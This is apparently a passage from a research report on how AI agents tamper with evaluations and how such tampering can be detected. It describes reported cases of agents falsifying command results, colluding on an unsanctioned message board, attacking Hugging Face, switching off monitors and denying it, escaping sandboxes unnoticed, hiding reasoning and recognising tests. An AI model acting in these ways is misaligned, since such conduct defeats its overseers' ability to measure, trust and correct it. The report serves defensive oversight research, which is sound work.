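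The o3 versions had received no safety training, so their results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The increase during training also varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side.

### The July 2026 incident

A much larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and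 a Redwood Research researcher found during six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But after reading the benchmark's published description, they assumed a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so according to METR the flags alone would have earned a perfect score.

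The agents then spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They looked for ways to learn how the scorer worked, replace the programs they had to attack, and falsify their own records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain commands whose recorded results the agents faked. All the cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, and it found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries. The agents' reasoning about these fakes was about the automatic scorer, and METR saw only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

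Interest in the scorer also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. These counts are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the transcripts and METR had no time to check its work in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Almost all the others were copies of an unreleased research model.

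METR could not establish whether the agents would have received passing scores. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and METR didn't closely study what the agents finally submitted. It also can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would have left less trace. The investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

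### Intent, confusion and badly designed tasks

The ability to falsify evidence is no longer in doubt, but many of these cases may involve confusion or a badly designed task. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. When it asked models about their attempts, they described them as wrong less than half the time and often said the actions were allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. (A model that wanted to hide its cheating might say the same.)

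Some of METR's cases from 2025 are ambiguous too. In one programming task, o3 often tried to read an answer key that it wrongly assumed was there. METR counted this as reward hacking but wasn't sure that looking for nonexistent answers was cheating. In another task, models used operations the instructions prohibited. METR couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten the instructions or had learned to break such rules for a higher score, so it left that task out.

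Impossible tasks make the behaviour look more common than it would otherwise. In one of AISI's most striking cases, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, while working on a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. Researchers have had a similar argument about tests in which models resort to blackmail. Lynch, an Anthropic researcher behind those tests, replies in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Similarly, an agent given an unsolvable task can report that it failed.

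Confusion is also a poor explanation when the agent's own words contradict it. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. In the July incident, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Human testers could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did, which gives some idea of how people understood the instructions. However, people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

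An agent's intent makes little difference to whether a test is valid, because under NIST's rule an unintended solution invalidates the measurement either way. Intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do after someone repairs the task. Zhong and colleagues give a partial answer, having added an option to stop and ask for a person to their impossible tasks. The option eliminated most of GPT-5's cheating on the larger tasks, but GPT-5 still cheated on 9% of them. It made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

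## Detecting tampered measurements in AI systems

An option to stop and ask for help reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it, so evaluators also need to recognise when an agent has faked its results. A laboratory that tests liveness detection makes its own masks, so it can label every picture as real or fake. An evaluator often has no such labels, because the cases that worry her are those where she can't tell whether the agent succeeded. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets to test whether a tampering detector could work without these labels.

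### Trusted and untrusted data

Each item in the datasets has an input, x, such as code that describes a series of actions. It also has several yes-or-no measurements (m₁, m₂ and so on), such as test results, and a truth, y, which is whether the intended outcome occurred.

In trusted data, the actions are simple enough for evaluators to rule out tampering, so every measurement equals y. Untrusted data cover a wider range of actions, and sometimes every measurement looks good even though y is "no". A developer might collect trusted data while an agent is still learning to imitate people, whose actions evaluators understand, and untrusted data later, when the agent is trained for reward and its actions become harder to follow.

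The detector starts as a language model that predicts the measurements from the input. As in the vault story, the model may also represent the truth. The difficulty is getting it to report the truth rather than what the measurements will show. The two are always the same on trusted data.

Roger and colleagues withheld y from the detectors during training. They used it to calculate each detector's AUROC on pairs of real and fake positives, and to train another detector as a ceiling for comparison. They also used it to choose which techniques to present in the main text, which may make the results look slightly too good.

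One-class detection of fake faces also works without labelled attacks, but it flags anything unusual. A tampering detector must accept real positives even when they look nothing like the trusted data.

### A diamond in a Python list

The first dataset turns the vault story into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called "vault". A protector and a robber each take actions, and then the program prints three measurements: whether the greatest shine in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

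| | Real positive | Negative | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds shiny glass to the end of the list | Does nothing | Adds a very hard rock to the front, and rewrites the shine check and the description |
| Robber | Takes the last object | Takes the last object | Takes the last object |
| Left in the vault | Diamond | Nothing | Rock |
| Shine | Good | Bad | Good |
| Hardness | Good | Bad | Good |
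| Description | Good | Bad | Good |

In the fake positive, the rock is as hard as a diamond, the rewritten shine check always returns 5, and the rewritten description always mentions a diamond. If the protector had left out the rock, the hardness check would have failed while the other two still passed. Mixed results like these are evidence of a failed attempt at tampering.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy action templates, which can't produce falsely good measurements, and 76 hard ones, which can. Trusted programs use only the easy templates.

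| Group | Programs |
|---|---|
| Trusted, all measurements good | 2,500 |
| Trusted, all bad | 2,500 |
| Untrusted, real positives | 8,000 |
| Untrusted, fake positives | 2,000 |
| Untrusted, all bad | 7,000 |
| Untrusted, mixed | 3,000 |

Fake positives make up 10% of the 20,000 untrusted programs but 20% of those whose measurements all look good. The validation data contain 40% fake positives, which gives a more precise AUROC.

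The validation data leave out programs in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have looked good even if it were gone. For example, the protector may have put a hard rock next to a diamond that nobody stole. Half of the generated programs were of this kind. Roger and colleagues argue that a developer could remove the incentive to tamper whether or not the detector flags these programs. But an evaluator would still want to know if an agent repaired the login page and also rewrote the tests, and the benchmark's scores don't show whether a detector would flag that.

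### Stories, altered texts and faulty functions

The other datasets have the same structure, but their material is less artificial or their predictions are harder. The last column below gives the language model's AUROC at predicting whether all the measurements would look good.

| Dataset | Measurements | Truth | Fake positives in training data | Prediction AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness, description | The diamond is in the vault | 8% | 0.93 |
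| Generated stories | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | The AI in the story made its target profit | 13% | 0.91 |
| Text properties | Whether an altered text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | The original text met a certain condition | 2% | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | The function is correct | 4.5% | 0.80 |

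GPT-4 wrote the stories, in which an AI describes how it will make a certain amount of money in a certain time. In one story, the AI instead plans to forge the bank's website and transaction records. GPT-4 also predicted what the auditor would find and judged whether the AI really made the money. The trusted stories use simple English. Some untrusted stories are deliberately confusing because the AI makes real money by hacking or forgery, or because somebody else tries to hide its success.

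The text-properties dataset is the most convoluted. A language model rewrites a text according to a list of rules, such as "if the text is technical, add a reference to a film". The detector must determine whether the last rule's condition applied. Other rules can add similar features, so all three measurements may look good even if that condition didn't apply.

Function correctness is the closest to the login repair. One fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes tests that add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The trusted functions are at most four lines long, and Roger and colleagues removed short functions that were wrong but passed some of the tests. The detector is given the tests along with the function, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

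### Training without the answers

All the techniques use the same penalty for wrong predictions. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, the penalty is

−ln(p) if the correct answer is yes, or −ln(1 − p) if it is no

A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is yes and 2.30 if it is no.

Most of the techniques train only a probe, a simple classifier attached to a larger model. The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The larger model stays the same, so the probe can use only information that the model's activity already contains in a simple form.

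In the table, "all good" means a prediction of whether every measurement looks good. The last five techniques are meant to improve on plain fine-tuning (further training of the whole model).

| Technique | Training data | What it learns to predict | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | All trusted items | All good | Whole model |
| Fine-tuning on all data | All items | All good, and each measurement | Whole model |
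| Trusted probe | All trusted items | All good | Probe |
| Probing for inconsistent measurements | All trusted items, and untrusted items with mixed measurements | Whether the measurements agree | Probe |
| Dirtiness probing | Trusted and untrusted items with all measurements good | Whether the item is trusted | Probe |
| Probing after concept erasure | All trusted items, with some information removed | All good | Probe |
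| Exclusion fine-tuning | All items, except that "all good" training leaves out untrusted items with a bad measurement | All good, and each measurement | Whole model |

**Fine-tuning on trusted data** works if the model happens to learn about the diamond rather than the measurements. That is more likely when the diamond is easier to track and the untrusted data aren't too different from the trusted data. **Fine-tuning on all data** produces the measurement predictor that the four probes attach to. The predictor can detect tampering without a probe only if it is less confident when the measurements look good for a strange reason. The **trusted probe** relies on the predictor learning something about the truth, but the probe may just pick up the predicted measurements again.

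**Probing for inconsistent measurements** uses failed tampering as a substitute for labelled fake positives. If two measurements show a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. Researchers train a probe to distinguish these items from trusted ones, hoping that successful tampering leaves similar signs in the model's activity. This is similar to training a biometric detector on clumsy masks and hoping that it also catches good ones.

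**Dirtiness probing** assumes that real positives in the untrusted data look somewhat unusual and fake positives look more unusual. The probe learns to separate trusted from untrusted items, and evaluators treat the items it rates most likely to be untrusted as the most suspicious.

**Probing after concept erasure** removes the information about whether all the measurements look good, since this can't distinguish a real positive from a fake one. The software averages the model's activity over untrusted items with all measurements good, and again over those with at least one bad. The difference between the averages is a direction, d. For activity h, the software then calculates

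h′ = h − (h · d ÷ d · d) × d

which removes the part of h that lies along d.

Suppose the activity is just two numbers. The first is 1 if all the measurements look good, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. The untrusted items with good measurements have an average activity of (1, 0.8), because 20% of them are fake, as in the diamond data. If the diamond is missing from all the other untrusted items, their average is (0, 0), which makes d = (1, 0.8).

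| Item | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, measurements good | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| Diamond stolen, measurements bad | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Diamond stolen, measurements faked | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) |

Before erasure, a probe could separate the trusted items using either number. Afterwards, it has to learn that (−0.10, 0.12) means yes and (0, 0) means no. The fake positive lies in the opposite direction from the real one, so it gets the lowest score.

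If only 1% of the items with good measurements were fake, the difference between yes and no in the trusted data would be over 20 times smaller and could easily disappear in noise. This may explain why the technique did best on the diamonds when fake positives were common.

**Exclusion fine-tuning** is meant to stop the model from learning to use signs of tampering in its overall prediction. An ordinary predictor has to learn that all the measurements look good either when the diamond is there or when every measurement has been faked. Exclusion fine-tuning still trains the predictions of individual measurements on every item, but it trains the overall prediction without the untrusted items that have a bad measurement. The hope is that the overall prediction will then depend only on the diamond. It may not, because fake positives remain in the training data with the label "all good".

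### Results on the four datasets

In the diamonds experiment, four techniques beat plain fine-tuning, even with language models that hadn't been trained on code and with obfuscated programs. Roger and colleagues write in their account of the experiment that all the techniques fell well short of a probe trained on the truth, but their summary table describes four as coming close. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can learn something about tampering without labelled examples, but it is unclear how much accuracy the detector loses.

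On the generated stories, probing for inconsistent measurements did best, followed by dirtiness probing and probing after concept erasure. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The trusted probe had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it usually scored fake positives above real ones. It had apparently learned a feature that correlated with success in the simple stories and with tampering in the others. A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect, so the model contained the information needed to tell real positives from fake ones.

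Probing for inconsistent measurements and dirtiness probing also beat plain fine-tuning on the text properties, though probing for inconsistent measurements remained well below the ceiling. On function correctness, plain fine-tuning did better than the more elaborate methods but worse than a probe trained on the truth.

Roger and colleagues attribute the failure on functions mainly to the models' poor predictions. They used a model with 2 billion parameters, and current models are far better at code, so the result may not apply to them. But mixed results are also less informative for functions. A function that passes four tests out of five probably has an ordinary bug, whereas a vault whose description includes "Diamond" but nothing hard is strange. Someone evaluating coding agents would have the same problem.

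Nobody optimised the tampering in these datasets to avoid detection. An agent that gets better at tampering would also leave fewer failed attempts to learn from. If it tries to fool three measurements and has the same independent chance of fooling each, attempts that fail on at least one would become rarer as that chance rises.

| Chance of fooling each measurement | All three fooled | Mixed results |
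|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

There are six mixed results for every complete fake at 50%, but more than 30 complete fakes for every mixed result at 99%. Developers could add examples of partial tampering written by people, or train a copy of the agent to tamper carelessly in a closed environment. Both approaches assume that skilled tampering produces the same signs in the model's activity as clumsy tampering.

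### Tasks that are hard to measure

A detector of this kind needs several measurements that are reliable unless someone tampers with them. In an online discussion of the benchmark, a researcher who had used it objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want very capable AI systems to do.

The objection is weak for a power station, because its owner can check the meters, the grid and the payments for electricity, and an agent that only pretended to generate power would have to tamper with all of them. The objection is much stronger for research. If people can recognise a good research plan only after the whole problem is solved, an agent could produce mediocre plans without falsifying anything. Redwood's researchers accept that even perfect tampering detection wouldn't catch this.

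They reply that the measurements can include anything a person might later observe. A person would examine the agent's proposed actions alongside predictions of their effects, including the results of any test she might run, and look for inconsistencies. She would miss some harmful effects because they take too long to appear or because people can't understand them. Others would normally be visible, but the agent could hide them, and tampering detection is meant to catch these.

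In another version, people read a detailed report of what the agent did to the code, the bank accounts or the factory, and their ratings determine the agent's reward. The detector lowers the reward if the agent interfered with the report. People don't have to design a separate instrument for each result, so the method can be used on more tasks. However, the report must be accurate, and the effects must appear soon enough to judge. The login repair meets both conditions, but a ten-year research strategy probably doesn't.

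### Unusual mechanisms inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano described in 2022, can work with a single measurement because it looks for an unusual process inside the model rather than a disagreement between sensors. When a model predicts that a camera will show a diamond, the prediction normally depends on the model's representation of the diamond. If it depends on a screen in front of the camera instead, the model makes the same prediction through a different process.

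A simple detector records the model's activity on trusted examples and measures how far a new case departs from it:

score = the sum, over all the internal numbers, of ((value − usual average) ÷ usual spread)²

If one number averages 10 on trusted data with a spread of 2, a value of 16 is three times that spread from the average and adds 9 to the score. This detector can flag something rare but harmless, just as a face detector can flag unusual pictures.

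In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors built from many kinds of internal features and scoring rules on models with a planted quirk, such as giving wrong answers when a certain name appears in the question. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the approach may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes ones would need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

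*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a newer method, which measures how well trusted examples explain the model's output. If they explain it poorly, the output probably came from an unusual process. On image models with backdoors (hidden triggers an attacker has planted), the method had an average rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. The rating rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for making the model less accurate. The method also improved on earlier ones for several kinds of backdoor in language models, including when the models had been altered to hide the backdoor from inspection.

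Backdoors may be easier to detect than tampering. Roger and colleagues point out that trusted examples in backdoor research, when available, usually resemble the rest of the clean data. An evaluator looking for tampering has only simple cases as trusted examples, so a difficult but honest login repair may be hard to explain from the trusted data, just as a faked one would be.

### Probes for truth and for awareness of tests

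Other researchers have looked for a model's representation of truth directly. In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels by using a basic rule of logic, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If the probe gives a statement probability p and its negation probability q, the penalty is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that outputs an uninformative 0.5 for everything. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the total is 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45.

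Properties other than truth also follow this rule. For example, "A person watching the camera would believe the diamond is there" and its negation are equally consistent. A language model trained on human writing may represent human beliefs more prominently than the truth, and the probe would then pick up the beliefs.

Probes are still useful as a first check because they read numbers that the model has already calculated, so they need little extra computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's own agents that starts with such probes. A language model then reviews cases, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. For example, if a probe flagged 1% of a million actions, the slower language model would review only 10,000. However, it might never review tampering that the probe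 missed.

Changing a model's internal activity can also show whether a test result is misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with this recognition while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so its rate in ordinary use may still differ from 8%.

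### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives evaluators another oversight sensor. An agent that special-cases two passwords may pass every test, but its reasoning might include something like "the tests only try two passwords, so I'll block those". A second model can read thousands of these reasoning transcripts and flag the suspicious ones.

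Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. They warn that this misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it less useful. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, and the monitor wasn't running at the time. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, so a monitor may find less when it checks future agents.

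UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a model as "monitorable" to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's May 2026 report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew partly on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, its tests showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

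The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures.

| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts that escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

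The maths result matters for tampering because a person needs far less than 40 minutes to work out how to special-case two passwords, so a capable agent may be able to do it without writing anything down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

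In the sandbox test, researchers told a pre-release version of the model, with its safeguards off, to escape from an isolated environment. A monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions, so action monitoring still makes difficult attacks riskier for the agent.

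Ordinary improvements to models may be causing part of the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that read both actions and reasoning as a core approach to stopping agents before they cause harm. If the reasoning reveals less, a defence that developers already use would become weaker.

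### Turning internal activity into words

If a model doesn't write down its reasoning, researchers can try to translate its internal activity into readable text. One method is the natural language autoencoder, which learns to compress the activity into a text description and then rebuild the activity from that description. The description therefore has to preserve information about the activity, though people may still misinterpret it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed awareness of being tested that the model hadn't put into words.

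Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. It measures how slight changes to the activity at one layer affect what the model produces later, averages these effects over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate new activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions give very noisy measurements, which spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activity, calculates a separate average for each group, and mostly discards the groups that translate badly. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

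These methods have changed what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now gives more attention to safety research that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. The team has also found a full account difficult to produce and has had more success translating network activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

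A translation is a measurement that can be wrong, and checking it requires other evidence of what the model was doing. In the diamond dataset, researchers can look in the vault. With a real agent, they may have only its actions, its written reasoning and another translation, all of which could be misleading in the same case. They also need access to the model. When METR investigated the July 2026 incident, it couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

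## Which biometric defences carry over to AI oversight

An evaluator who can run an AI model can repeat a test under different conditions as often as she likes, with the model remembering none of its earlier attempts, which a bank can't do with a fraudster. METR lacked this advantage when it investigated the July 2026 incident. But an agent also has advantages over a fraudster, so a defence that works in a bank's app may work better or worse in an evaluation. Nobody seems to have tested the biometric defences side by side on AI agents, so the verdicts here are inferred from each defence's assumptions and from research on agents.

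### How an agent differs from a fraudster

A fraudster learns about a detector by trying to get past it, and he loses time and money on every rejected mask. But an AI agent may have had thousands of attempts before the evaluation starts, because its developer may have trained it on the score that the evaluator wants to protect. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a detector can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop.

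Fraudsters can sell instructions for making a mask, but the buyer still needs the skill to make it well. Copies of a model have the same skills, so if one copy finds a method and shares it, the others can use it immediately. The message board in the July 2026 incident shows that supposedly isolated copies may find a way to communicate. Copies that can't communicate may still find the same method, because they start from the same model and the same task.

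The evaluator also often lacks the ground truth a biometric laboratory has, so she may be unable to tell whether her tamper detector was right to accept a run.

A person overseeing an AI agent controls the conditions much more closely than a bank checking a customer's identity. She can reset the agent's computer and run the same agent 100 times, changing one detail of the task each time. She can keep the agent away from the program that writes the log, whereas the bank's customer holds the camera used for the check. With enough access to the model, she can also examine its internal activity.

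### Traces in the record of the agent's actions

Passive detection of fake faces depends on the fake leaving traces that the camera can record. A forged log line can be identical to a genuine one, so the finished log may contain no trace of the forgery. The trace is in the agent's earlier actions, such as the command that changed the file. This defence therefore carries over only where evaluators have a full record of those actions and the agent couldn't edit that record.

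Checking only the finished work isn't enough to detect cheating by AI agents. In *BenchShield* (2026), 314 of 456 records of agent runs (69%) contained reward hacking, and 80 contained more than one separate episode. The agents usually did legitimate work first and cheated in the middle of the run, which neither a scan of the starting conditions nor a check of the final answer catches.

A full record can take hours to read, though. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a collection of 169 records in which research agents cheat. The median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 11 hours to read a million characters.

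Language models read transcripts faster than people do, and some are good at detecting reward hacking. Quan and colleagues gave six models 5,021 transcripts from six public collections and asked how likely each transcript was to contain reward hacking. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962 without special training. But the four strongest models that had read all six collections were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections of long records in which agents use tools than on the rest. The share of cheats they caught fell by about 25 percentage points. These records are the most like real agent work, although the collections also differ in other ways that could explain the drop.

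Training a detector helped unevenly, much as it did for faces. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of six collections and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on one collection, School of Reward Hacks. A detector trained on open-ended answers had an AUROC of 0.997 on other open-ended answers but 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, which is worse than guessing.

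Reading traces therefore works on agents to some extent, but it has the same weakness as in biometrics. A detector that does well on familiar collections may rely on features that the next agent's records won't have.

### No standard appearance for good work

One-class detection assumes that genuine examples resemble one another, as live faces do. Well-done tasks have no comparable physical signature. A good fix for a login bug may take two lines of code or two hundred, and an honest agent may solve a hard problem in a way nobody has seen before.

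Even ordinary work looks different when a different model does it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether transcripts of real use looked like tests. Each model judged transcripts from all six. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, although it should have explained none, and the main cause was writing style. An evaluator who used one agent's transcripts to define normal work might therefore get many false alarms when the developer released a new version.

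Modelling genuine behaviour is more promising for narrow, repetitive jobs. If an agent matches invoices to payments a thousand times a day, evaluators can check several hundred cases by hand and learn what an honest run looks like. They can also look for unusual processes inside the model, but detectors for these have so far worked on some tasks and failed on others. For varied or difficult work, this approach is probably the weakest of the biometric defences.

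### Tests chosen after the work is finished

A bank's random challenge to a customer works if an attacker can't produce the right response in time. A time limit is little use against an AI agent that has repaired a login page, because the agent can write a plausible explanation of its repair in seconds. The evaluator can test the login page instead. She stops the agent, copies the code to a clean computer, and only then picks the passwords to try. Unlike a live face swap, which can follow any instruction, the finished code can't change in response to her choice.

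Suppose the page rejects the two passwords in the original tests but wrongly admits 5% of other invalid entries. The chance that she misses the fault is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, with 20 random invalid entries, and 0.6% with 100. Running the extra 80 entries takes little effort, whereas a bank can't ask a customer for 100 head turns.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar principle. Software grades the agent's work by recomputing the result, so a forged report of success doesn't help the agent.

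The defence assumes that someone can test the result afterwards and that the result behaves the same way in a test as in use. Because models may write code that recognises particular tests, the clean computer should resemble the real one. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test also makes agents worse at solvable tasks. An evaluator can reduce this effect by giving the agent some tests and keeping others back. If both assumptions hold, random checks should work better on an agent's output than on faces.

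### Sensors that fail together

Designers combine sensors on the assumption that a fake that fools one is unlikely to fool the others. A mask-maker needs different materials to get the shape, heat and infrared reflection right. An agent might also need different methods for different sensors, but rewarding it for making every sensor's readings look good also rewards it for fooling them all, as with the cameras in the vault.

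Combining sensors helps less when they share weaknesses, and language models from different companies may share them. The four strongest models in *RH-Detect* came from three companies, yet all did worse on the same two collections. Their errors are therefore probably correlated, and multiplying their miss rates would underestimate the chance that they all miss. GPT-5 Nano was the weakest model overall and flagged 35.3% of honest transcripts, but it had the highest accuracy, 83.0%, of the five models tested on those two collections. Adding a mediocre detector with different weaknesses may therefore help more than adding another good one that fails on the same transcripts.

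Combining different kinds of evidence is probably better. For the login repair, an evaluator could compare the agent's commands, the results of fresh tests on a clean computer, and a log the agent couldn't reach. If these disagree, she has a reason to investigate. The defence carries over in part, but only experiments with agents that try to fool all the sensors can show how independent the sensors' errors are.

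### Control of the channel

Signed capture and attestation assume that the attacker can't reach the signing key or the sensor. This is doubtful in a bank's remote check, because the fraudster owns the phone. Evaluators, however, usually own or rent the computers an agent works on, so they can run the tests from an untouched copy, send each log entry to a machine the agent can't access, and hash every file before and after the run.

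An agent that has permission to change its monitor may interfere with oversight even during routine work. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents switched off safety monitoring during ordinary coding tasks and that one of them denied it. The reason is still unknown. Agents without permission to change the monitor couldn't have switched it off so easily.

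An independent record also helps evaluators work out afterwards what happened. In the *BenchShield* study, some agents tried to cheat by exploiting a weakness that the grader didn't have. Annotators could settle these cases only because the grader's output and the reward records had survived. The usual records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the reward. *BenchShield* therefore recommends checking the environment for weaknesses before a run and recording evidence from the grading system during the run.

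Isolation can fail in less obvious places. Some graders opened the agent's finished file in a way that let code inside it run during grading, which gave the agent access to the decision stage after it had finished its work. Agents have also broken out of environments that their developers thought were secure. Protecting the log doesn't help if the agent staged the events it records. Even so, control of the channel is the biometric defence that carries over best, because an evaluator can satisfy the assumption it depends on, which a bank usually can't.

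### Keeping the checks secret

An evaluator can keep some attack types secret from the developers of tamper detectors, as NIST did in its face test. She may also want to hide checks from the agent, for example by leaving a test file unprotected to see whether the agent edits it. This works only if the agent can't tell the checks from real work.

That assumption was already doubtful in 2025. Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. According to Li and colleagues, the models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. That same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

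Newer models are generally better at telling tests from real use. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank a real transcript as more test-like than an evaluation transcript in about one pair in nine. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the US level within months. One of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60% for awareness in tests by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

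Li and colleagues asked their models directly, so the results show what models can recognise when asked. An agent busy with a task may never consider the question, though some do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

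Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

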